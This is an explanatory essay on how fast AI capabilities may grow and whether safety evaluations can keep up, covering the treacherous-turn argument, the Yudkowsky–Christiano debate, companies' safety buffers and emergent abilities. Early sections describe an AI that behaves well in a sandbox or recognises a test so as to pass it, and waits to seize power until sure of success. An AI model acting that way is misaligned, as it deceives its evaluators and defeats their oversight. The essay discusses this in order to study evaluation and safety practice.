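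Readers in the online group on Bostrom's book raised a good objection in the comments on *Superintelligence 6*. They asked why an AI that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet already, while it was learning to read, and why its developers would not have bought more hardware if it was cheap and useful. One reader suggested that weaker systems might be unable to use these resources at all, but then something must explain why the ability to use them appears suddenly. The AI might also earn or steal the money for more computers. That could make a big difference to a few people working in a basement, but much less to a project that already has a government's budget.

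The objection has held up well, because the resources that sat idle in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario are now largely in use. Developers trained language models on huge amounts of internet text long before the models could write a decent essay, and the largest training runs already use enormous numbers of chips.

Smaller overhangs remain. The better software that made GPT-4 Turbo much more successful at exploiting memory bugs drew on ability the model already had. A company that has just trained a large model owns enough computers to run many copies of it, so a test of one copy may understate what all of them could do together. A new method that used today's chips far more efficiently would mean a much larger overhang, but that would again require a missing ingredient.

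### The test that nobody can repeat

If a jump happened, evaluators would have results only for earlier systems. They could confine the new system to a controlled environment, often called a sandbox, and watch how it behaves. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes Bostrom's objection that friendly and unfriendly AIs would both have reason to behave well in the sandbox, because both want to get out. Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win.

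Some made-up numbers show how this can make a test useless. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has harmful aims, and that a harmless model would pass their test 99% of the time. If a harmful model is too simple to disguise itself, it might pass only 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is harmful from 50% to 17%. But if a harmful model can recognize the test and behave harmlessly during it, it also passes 99% of the time, and the chance stays at 50%. The evaluators see a pass in both cases and may not know which case they are in.

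Experience could also make people overconfident. In Bostrom's scenario, they have spent years watching AI systems become safer as they became smarter, so when they test a dangerous one, they expect the good results it gives.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into the time before AI could kill everyone and the time after. Engineers can run as many tests as they like before that point, but their safeguards have to work on the first try after it. The book compares this to space probes, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot bring back for repair after launch. Unlike with AI, engineers can build another probe if one fails. The problem exists even if progress is gradual, but a jump makes it worse because the last systems engineers can safely test would be much less like the first one they cannot.

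The one-try problem applies more to some tests than to others. Evaluators can measure again and again whether a model can break into a computer or write a persuasive lie. But they may be unable to repeat a test of what the model would do with a real chance to seize power. They can stage a fake chance, but that works only as long as the model can't tell it is fake.

Christiano replies that the first attempt should come from a weak system. If one AI could go from ordinary ability to taking over the world in a day, years earlier another could have done it in a month, and that one would have acted first. A month would give people time to notice something and perhaps stop it. Evaluators would also have time for automated tests and some expert probing, though probably not for a study with volunteers.

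Yudkowsky replies that the weaker system would wait until it was sure of success. He also doubts that people would make good use of a warning. In 2021, well into the Covid pandemic, he complained that rich countries were not rushing to build more vaccine factories.

The argument for a single try is strongest if every AI that would lose correctly predicts this and so does nothing. People who plan crimes often misjudge their chances, and AI systems might too. If an AI tried and failed, evaluators would get the evidence they need, but a developer would be reckless to count on that in a safety plan.

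### The argument from human evolution

The best evidence that intelligence can jump is that it seems to have done so once. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, and Yudkowsky says the two species still share 95% of their DNA. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, which are somewhat cleverer, and roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans, who developed mathematics, nuclear weapons and spacecraft.

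Seven million years is short compared with the roughly 500 million years that animals had already been evolving. If those 500 million years correspond to the history of AI from 1955 to 2021, seven million correspond to about one year. Its author calls the comparison very forced, and there is no obvious reason the two timescales should match.

In 2008, Yudkowsky said this evidence only lightly suggested a threshold, since seven million years allow for many separate changes, each of which may have made the next one easier. By 2021 he relied on it much more. He argued that natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in that time, so some fairly small change must turn a chimpanzee's abilities into something far more general.

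To support the reply that evolution was not selecting for technological ability, Christiano gives two reasons why it might have missed an easy improvement. Natural selection does not favor skills that will only matter to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who may gain little from teaching others even when the group gains a lot. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that designs excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department, then sees sales jump overnight when it finally opens one. A company focused on profit, as AI companies are, would have opened one years earlier.

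Yudkowsky thinks it does not matter why evolution took so long, because human brains prove that a general ability is possible. Natural selection shaped them for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans, yet they can also design nuclear plants. In his view, AI developers may find many useful but shallower methods first, but someone could still find the general one later.

Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* critiques Christiano's reply, which it splits into two claims. The first is that a simple change would have made chimpanzees, or some other animal, much better at accumulating culture, meaning knowledge they learn from one another and pass on. Ngo gave this a 50% chance. The second is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. He gave this a 30% chance. If the reply depends on both claims and they are independent,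 it has a 15% chance of being right. Ngo did not multiply the probabilities himself, and he called them very rough.

Ngo's doubts about the first claim come partly from the arithmetic of copying. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives about 10 rounds of copying on average. At 95% it survives 20, and at 99% it survives 100. This is the same formula as for the nuclear pile, with accuracy in place of *k*. So culture may have been nearly useless to animals that copied badly, and then become very valuable after a modest improvement in memory or attention. In that case the benefit arrived abruptly, and not because evolution had overlooked something simple. Something similar could happen in AI even if developers were aiming for it all along.

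Against the second claim, Ngo points out that researchers overlook things too. Many gave up on neural networks, now the basis of nearly all advanced AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early form in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Developers also choose a training task and let an automatic process adjust the model, rather than designing its abilities piece by piece. The task may be only loosely related to what they want, so they could miss an important ability for much the same reason evolution did.

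All this moved Ngo only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He called Christiano's reply plausible but far from fully convincing. A year later, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he defended a more specific version of that reply. He argued that chimpanzees evolved without a growing stock of culture to learn from, so there was little selection for using general intelligence to develop technology, and that this selection became much stronger once such a stock existed.

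Quintin Pope goes further in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, which attributes the jump to a bottleneck peculiar to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it disappears when they die, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Humans found a way to pass on what they had learned as well, so their knowledge could build up much faster than their genes changed.

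If Pope is right, AI has little to gain from repeating this jump, because developers have been training models on humanity's accumulated writing from early on. If the human advantage came mainly from a change in the brain, developers might still have a similar change to discover. These explanations are hard to separate using the fossil record, because better brains and richer culture developed together. Yudkowsky also accepts that the comparison has limits. *New report*, an outline of his 2013 paper on the economics of self-improving AI, calls it almost certain that the difficulty of improving intelligence follows different curves for evolution and for AI engineers. So the human case shows that a small design change can have enormous effects, but it doesn't show that such a change remains to be found in AI.

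### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano complained in 2021 that Yudkowsky's view was hard to test because it predicted wild events at the end and nothing unusual before then. The two looked for a nearer event they disagreed about, and found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (early 2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

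On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. According to Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, like the human contestants, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools or internet access. Google's system also reached gold level, but neither system solved the hardest problem.

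The deadline caused some confusion. According to the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Yudkowsky had at one point talked about the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano wanted an AI built before that year's contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result should double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Someone who thought Christiano ten times as likely to be right should now think him five times as likely. Five independent results of this strength, in total, would lead that person to favour Yudkowsky by about three to one. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved only about 10% towards Christiano, since both men had thought gold unlikely.

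Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But few people had worked on getting AI to prove theorems, he said, so there was hardly any trend to break, and a win would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. He added that it would also be little evidence about investment in commercially important areas, because proving theorems was not one. Neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance of a gold medal even higher than Yudkowsky did.

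The result is also better evidence about how fast AI improves than about whether it improves in jumps. Google's systems had reached silver-medal level in July 2024, a year before the gold. Christiano had given a bronze or silver perhaps a 20% chance, much higher than his estimate for a gold, and had said that neither would change his mind. The gold was one medal above the previous year's result, though it would have looked like a leap to someone who had last checked in 2021.

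## How large a gain between tests can evaluation absorb?

AI progress that looks gradual to someone who checks every month will look like a leap to someone who checks every four years. Evaluators check far more often than every four years, but AI still improves during each evaluation cycle. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much.

### The gain in one evaluation cycle

Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every *T* months and that an evaluation cycle lasts *L* months. Capability then doubles *L*/*T* times during the cycle. If a jump adds another *J* doublings, capability grows by a factor of 2^(*J* + *L*/*T*) before the safeguards are ready. For a three-month cycle, this gives:

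| Doubling time | Jump | Growth during the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | None | 1.35 times |
| 3.6 months | None | 1.78 times |
| 1 month | None | 8 times |
| 7 months | Three doublings | 10.8 times |

The two longer doubling times are close to those researchers have measured for the length of tasks AI can complete, but the one-month doubling time is hypothetical.

The growth is in the best model that developers can build, not in the model that evaluators are testing. In the last two rows, the safeguards for the old model are ready just as the company has a new one that is eight or eleven times as capable. One of those rows describes a smooth curve and the other a jump, so very fast smooth growth can cause evaluators much the same problem as a jump.

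After the jump, growth returns to its old rate, so the total gain is about 15-fold after two cycles and 20-fold after three. With a one-month doubling time, it is instead 64-fold after two cycles and 512-fold after three.

They also call for different remedies, because faster testing helps with fast growth but does little about jumps. If evaluators shortened the cycle from three months to two weeks, growth at the one-month rate would fall from 8 times to about 1.4 times per cycle. In the case with the jump, it would fall only from 10.8 times to 8.4 times, because nearly all of the growth happens at once.

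OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes something like the fast, smooth case. One sign of "Critical" self-improvement is that AI produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and sustains this for several months. At four weeks per generation, a three-month evaluation cycle would span about three generations. OpenAI worries that its current oversight practices would no longer be enough to find and deal with new risks at that speed.

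The calculation assumes that the developer continues development without waiting, when it could pause. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time, which would be wrong if AI were speeding up its own development. And it treats capability as a single number, although skills in hacking and biology may grow at different rates.

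To use the calculation, evaluators also need to know how far a model is from the dangerous level, because a growth factor doesn't measure danger. Tenfold growth may not matter much if the model is a hundred times below that level, but growth of 1.35 times could be too much if it is almost there.

### Where to put the alarm

A safety buffer leaves room for growth by setting the alarm below the dangerous level. For example, if models become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and a company wants a sixfold buffer, its alarm has to go off at 100 units.

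The worst case is a model that scores just under 100, because the company carries on as normal. All of the following then has to fit between 100 and 600:

- growth until the next test
- growth while evaluators run that test and engineers put safeguards in place
- any jump
- improvements that people make to a finished model without retraining it from scratch.

If the next test is three months away and the evaluation cycle takes another three, the company needs room for six months of growth. The table shows where its best model would be by then, with and without a discovery that makes it perform like a model with five times the effective compute.

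| Doubling time | After six months | With a fivefold improvement as well |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 180 | 900 |
| 3.6 months | 320 | 1,600 |
| 1 month | 6,400 | 32,000 |

A sixfold buffer is enough for ordinary growth at the two slower rates, but the later improvement takes the model past 600 in both cases. A jump of three doublings would also exceed the buffer, since it multiplies capability by eight.

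A company could choose a much larger buffer, but this would cause more false alarms. An alarm at 10 units would go off for many harmless models, and each time the company would have to spend money on safeguards it did not yet need or explain why it was ignoring its own rule.

Setting the alarm is also difficult in practice, because evaluators can measure a model's test score but not how close it is to being dangerous. To set the alarm at 100, they need to know what a model scores when it has one-sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. Nobody has built a dangerous model, so they have to extrapolate. If the relevant skill appears only near the dangerous level, the score at 100 may look no different from the score at 10.

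### Improvements without retraining

The fourth item on the list is easy to overlook, because a model can become more capable after its tests even if its developer does nothing. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a safety buffer mainly for this reason, though they credit Anthropic's policy of the same year with already using one.

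They looked at five kinds of improvement, including the methods that evaluators use for elicitation. To compare these, they calculated a "compute-equivalent gain", which estimates how many times as much training computation a model would need to reach the same score without the improvement.

In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to rate 100 attempted solutions to a maths problem and submit the one it rated highest. With this help, a small model beat one that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was a factor of more than 26. The additional training used only about 0.05% of the original computation, although running the system took 200 times as much computation as before. In another example, a model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools gained a factor of more than 20 on questions about facts, arithmetic and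 dates.

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20, similar to the AI Security Institute's figures for elicitation. Gains of 5 and 20 equal 2.3 and 4.3 doublings of effective compute. The additional training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the computation for training GPT-4 at about $50 million, and 0.01% of that is $5,000, which many people who could never train such a model could afford to spend on improving one.

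These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers, and researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks that make their methods look good. Most of the improvements were also fairly narrow. A calculator improves a model's arithmetic but is unlikely to help it plan a cyberattack. Combining two improvements probably achieves less than their separate gains suggest. A gain of 20 on a maths test is still a good reason to leave some safety margin, though it does not make a model as dangerous as one trained with 20 times the computation.

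Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best improvements available and treating the result as a lower bound. A low pass mark can serve as a buffer for improvements that nobody has found yet. Anthropic's rule at the time counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and set off the alarm if the model passed half of the tasks.

A developer that watches how customers use its model may need only a smaller buffer, because it can step in when someone starts to build a dangerous improvement. It can no longer do this once it has published the model for anyone to download, so it should have a larger buffer before it publishes.

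The problem has probably grown since 2023. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that a growing share of AI's gains comes from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computation when answering. A company that schedules its tests only by the size of its training runs could miss many of these gains.

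### Anthropic's original rule

Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic would run a full set of tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of improvements to existing models. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer between the warning level and the dangerous level. Because the buffer was larger than the fourfold step, a model just under the warning level at one test should have crossed it by the next, before reaching the dangerous level.

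How much time this left depends on how fast effective compute grows. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computation and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would give 81-fold growth in a year, which is close to what Anthropic means by a dramatic acceleration of AI research. The next table starts with a model just under the alarm and gives the time between the next test and the dangerous level. Each test happens at the end of the interval or after fourfold growth, whichever comes first.

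| Growth per year | Tests every three months | Tests every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 6.8 months left | 3.8 months left |
| 81-fold | 1.9 months left | 1.1 months left |

A company that needs three months to test a model and put safeguards in place would have enough time with either interval at the slower rate, but with neither at the faster rate. This calculation does not allow for jumps in capability or later improvements.

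In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold buffer, so it never used the two together. It kept only the fourfold trigger. It said the three-month schedule had pushed staff to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. It also concluded that the science of evaluation was not mature enough for anyone to say with confidence how large the buffer should be.

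The company also had trouble keeping to its own rule. The October 2024 entry in its public history of the policy lists several shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish a sixfold buffer, and relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

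The missing buffer is more interesting than the three-day delay, which hardly matters. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal because capability was then improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future. But one purpose of a buffer is to protect people if progress turns out not to be smooth, so a company that drops it because progress has been smooth so far is relying more heavily on an assumption that might fail.

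### The margins in current frameworks

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect in July has no fixed multiple of effective compute as a trigger. The company instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that these reports go further than the documents that accompany each new model by also assessing the overall level of risk.

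Anthropic's Risk Reports can describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so the latest report may be seven months out of date just before the next one appears. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, capability would have grown almost fourfold in that time. To cover such gaps, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It also promises one for a model it uses only internally, within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Because the 30 days begin with that decision, they don't limit how long Anthropic can take to notice the greater risks.

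OpenAI does not test on a fixed schedule either. Under its 2025 framework, it runs automated tests before every "covered" deployment. Covered deployments include each new frontier model it plans to release, any agent that substantially extends what AI can do (even if only staff will use it), and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. If the results warrant a closer look, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts. It treats all results as a lower bound on capability, but the framework's sections on testing do not specify a buffer size.

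Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes the buffer more explicit. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to signal that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up so much that the buffer looks too small, the company may test more often or change the threshold. DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. It repeats the assessment for later versions if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for considering the model safe.

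| Company | When it tests or reports | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Reports every three to six months, and extra analyses of significantly more capable models | No fixed number since 2024 |
| OpenAI | Before each covered deployment | Indicative thresholds, with results as a lower bound |
| Google DeepMind | Before a new frontier model's first release, and after material gains | Adjustable alert thresholds, with no published number |

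None of these companies publishes a number for the calculation, so outsiders can't work out whether DeepMind's buffer, for example, could absorb a fourfold gain.

DeepMind may also raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company considers the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but the company making the decision also wants to release the model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a Substack newsletter, welcomes much of the latest update but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

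*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses across the industry. It scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The study used earlier versions of the Anthropic and DeepMind frameworks, and it scored companies' promises rather than their conduct. A company can be more careful than its published policy requires, but outsiders can't rely on that.

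OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows that a developer can gain time by tightening safeguards before it is certain what a model can do. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. It paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). More than three weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, in which it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

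The written framework was less well prepared. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, it was still promising that update. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has since published further safeguards for research, internal use and release, including a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That could limit the damage once someone has noticed a problem, but it does not help them notice it sooner.

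### Testing after a noticed gain

Anthropic and DeepMind both rely partly on noticing that a model has improved before they analyse it again. The main criticism of this approach is that it works only if the gain is smaller than the buffer. If a company's model is just under the alarm level and its next one is eight times as capable, the gain exceeds a sixfold buffer before staff notice it. Barnett and Thiergart's warning about models that pass both levels between tests applies here, and a rule to test promptly after each gain does not help.

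The harm from a large gain depends on what the model can do before it is tested. DeepMind checks for material gains when it finishes a round of further training, so it should usually catch a large one before customers get the model. The danger that remains is inside the company, during training or internal use. Testing part-way through training would reduce that danger by dividing one large gain between tests into several smaller ones. OpenAI does this for models that it thinks might pose a severe risk before they are released.

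Staff may also fail to notice the gain. DeepMind judges whether a model has improved partly by its scores on general benchmarks, and a model could become much better at one dangerous skill without those scores changing much. The company may also run short versions of its danger tests, which would help more if it always ran them.

Developers can reasonably defend flexible timing by arguing that a rushed test can be worse than a late one. At ninefold growth a year, waiting three extra months means growth by a factor of about 1.7. Letting a model reason step by step can produce a larger gain than that, and some of Anthropic's tests in 2024 omitted this and other basic techniques. If the extra time lets evaluators find such omissions, the later test gives them a better idea of what the model can do.

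This defence becomes weaker as growth speeds up. If capability doubled every month, it would grow eightfold in three extra months, and better elicitation might not make up for that. OpenAI tries to avoid the choice by running automated tests often and occasionally using slower studies to check that those tests still work. This seems the best available schedule, as long as the automated tests measure the right skills. If they miss one, OpenAI may not find out until the next slower study.

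## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

A developer that tracks a model's general capability may still be surprised by one skill, because a single skill can improve much less evenly than the average. Researchers noticed this in the first very large language models. Such a model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its average prediction error, called the loss, falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation, data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that some particular abilities change abruptly all the same:

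- Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion managed 8%, and the one with 175 billion managed 80%.
- DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, at every size below 6 billion parameters. Guessing gives 25%. At 280 billion parameters it scored 60%.
- When a Google model grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13%. It had improved very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

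A model's average score across many tasks is easier to predict than its score on any one task. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any one day. If a benchmark averages 100 tasks and a model goes from 0% to 100% on one of them, the average rises by one percentage point.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. They listed more than twenty examples, including these:

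| Ability | Model in which it appeared | Parameters | Training computation, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 1 |
| Solving maths word problems by reasoning step by step | LaMDA | 68 billion | 6 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 13 |
| Answering questions designed to invite false answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 22 |
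| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 109 |

The last row shows how easily people can misread a failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance on that task even at its largest size, and its developers suspected the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, also failed at 62 billion parameters but succeeded at 540 billion.

Some methods of drawing out a model's abilities also work only once models are large enough. Asking a model to reason step by step gave no advantage until models reached about 100 billion parameters. An evaluator who tried the method on a small model and then stopped using it would have underestimated models above that size.

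How sudden these gains look depends partly on the gaps between models. GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% on addition took about 13 times as much computation, which is nearly two years of growth if computation quadruples each year. A developer who trained several models in between might have seen addition improve in stages.

### The scoring objection

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Under an all-or-nothing score, a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right gets the same score as one that writes nonsense. A model can therefore improve steadily at each digit for a long time before its score rises.

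Suppose an answer has *L* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, it gets all of them right with probability *p*^*L*. For an answer with 20 steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

Accuracy per step rises by 18 points from top to bottom, while the rate of full success rises by 66. A short test makes the change look even sharper. On a test with only 50 questions, a model with 80% accuracy per step has a better than even chance of solving none, so evaluators might conclude that it cannot do the task.

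Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by how far each was from the correct string of digits, the improvement was smooth rather than sudden. They then went back to all-or-nothing scoring with many more questions, and even the small models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a mark only if the model ranks the correct option first. For Google's LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which accounts for how much probability the model puts on each option. They could also create "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

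This is good evidence that many of the reported jumps required no sudden change inside the model, but it doesn't explain all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied the Brier score to MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, and still found no improvement until the training loss fell below a certain level. The probability models assigned to the correct answer behaved the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some sharp transitions but that others also appear in smooth measures.

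### When only complete success counts

A jump may still matter to anyone who uses the model, even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right about its cause. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The answer 37 is closer than −2.591, but the user wants 38. Many harmful tasks are similar. If all 20 steps of an attack must work, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time is nearly useless and a model at 98% usually succeeds, even if the improvement from 80% to 98% was gradual.

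A 2026 hacking test shows the difference between the two kinds of score. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploring it to taking it over completely, and estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, a solid but unremarkable gain over the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16. But Mythos Preview also took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

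Partial success can also be harmful, since an intruder who gets through 22 steps may already have stolen something. As with the five-step cyberattack, scoring each step gives evaluators some warning before a model can complete them all.

That warning depends on knowing the steps in a task. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, compares an all-or-nothing test to a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Someone measuring the jumps could predict this rise. For many real tasks, however, nobody knows how to divide the work into simpler parts until someone has done it. Shah and colleagues add that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, which makes the jump look more predictable than it was.

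### Sudden learning during training

Abilities can also change abruptly while a single model is learning. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on simple mathematical puzzles. A network would first memorize the examples it had seen while doing no better than chance on new ones. Long afterward, its accuracy on new ones would go from chance to perfect. They named this delayed generalization "grokking".

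The change inside a network can be more gradual than the change in its score. In an experiment that Windows on Theory describes, a network's error on a puzzle fell suddenly, but the network had already been giving more and more weight to the relevant inputs. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites recent evidence that grokking may also occur in large language models, with different abilities arriving at different times. If so, a smooth overall curve could partly be the sum of many small jumps that do not coincide.

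More recent experiments have found similar jumps in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. Companies train agents this way, so the method matters more now than puzzles in small networks do. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model with 4 billion parameters on programming puzzles based on an old computer game about sorting robots. The puzzles used a new programming language, so the model could not have memorized solutions. On one family of puzzles, it found no complete solution even with 128 attempts per puzzle.

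Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because it never produced one. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This helped at first, but the partial score levelled off after about 100 training steps, with the rate of complete solutions still below 0.01%. So they used partial credit only as a warm-up, then went back to rewarding complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then it found the key strategy, and its success rate quickly rose to nearly 100%.

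In this case, nobody could have predicted the jump from the smoother score, which had stopped rising well before it, or from the model's repeated failures. A model that fails a puzzle 128 times in a row probably has a success rate below about 2% on it, but that limit applies only to the model as tested. The experiment used a small model and artificial puzzles, and the researchers were looking for a way to make the model learn, so the result does not show how often such jumps happen by accident.

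*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why progress can stall and then jump as tasks get longer. A model masters the short tasks first. On longer ones it rarely earns a reward, and when it does, it has often made mistakes and reached the right answer by luck, so it learns little. Once it produces enough correct solutions to learn from, it improves rapidly. In this theory the same plateau and jump recur at each new length, so an agent could appear stuck on long tasks shortly before it masters them.

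Developers often keep training a model after they first test it. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the first version. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. An evaluation of the first version would have been out of date, even though the product's name had not changed.

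### Identical runs with different results

Most plots of ability against size show one model at each size, which hides the effect of chance. Each training run uses a random seed, which determines the model's starting values and often the order of the training data. Two runs with different seeds usually end with almost the same loss, but the resulting models may have different abilities.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that had not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

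A made-up example shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose a successful run scores 80 and a failed run scores 0, and that the chance of success is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. The average over many runs rises steadily from 16 to 40 to 64. But a developer who trains one model of each size sees only one score per size. The small model will most likely score 0 and the large one 80, while the medium one is equally likely to score either.

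Models with too few layers never learned the longer sums, whatever the seed, so chance was not the only factor. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule did not create them.

They found the same pattern in a real language model, but only after damaging it. They made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset some of the final parts of each, and retrained the copies on news articles mixed with MMLU exam questions. When 5% of the mixture was exam questions, most copies scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all of them did at least about as well as guessing. A model three times the size did so consistently at 10%. The copies that failed had mostly not learned how to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so the result is better evidence about using knowledge in a test than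 about having it.

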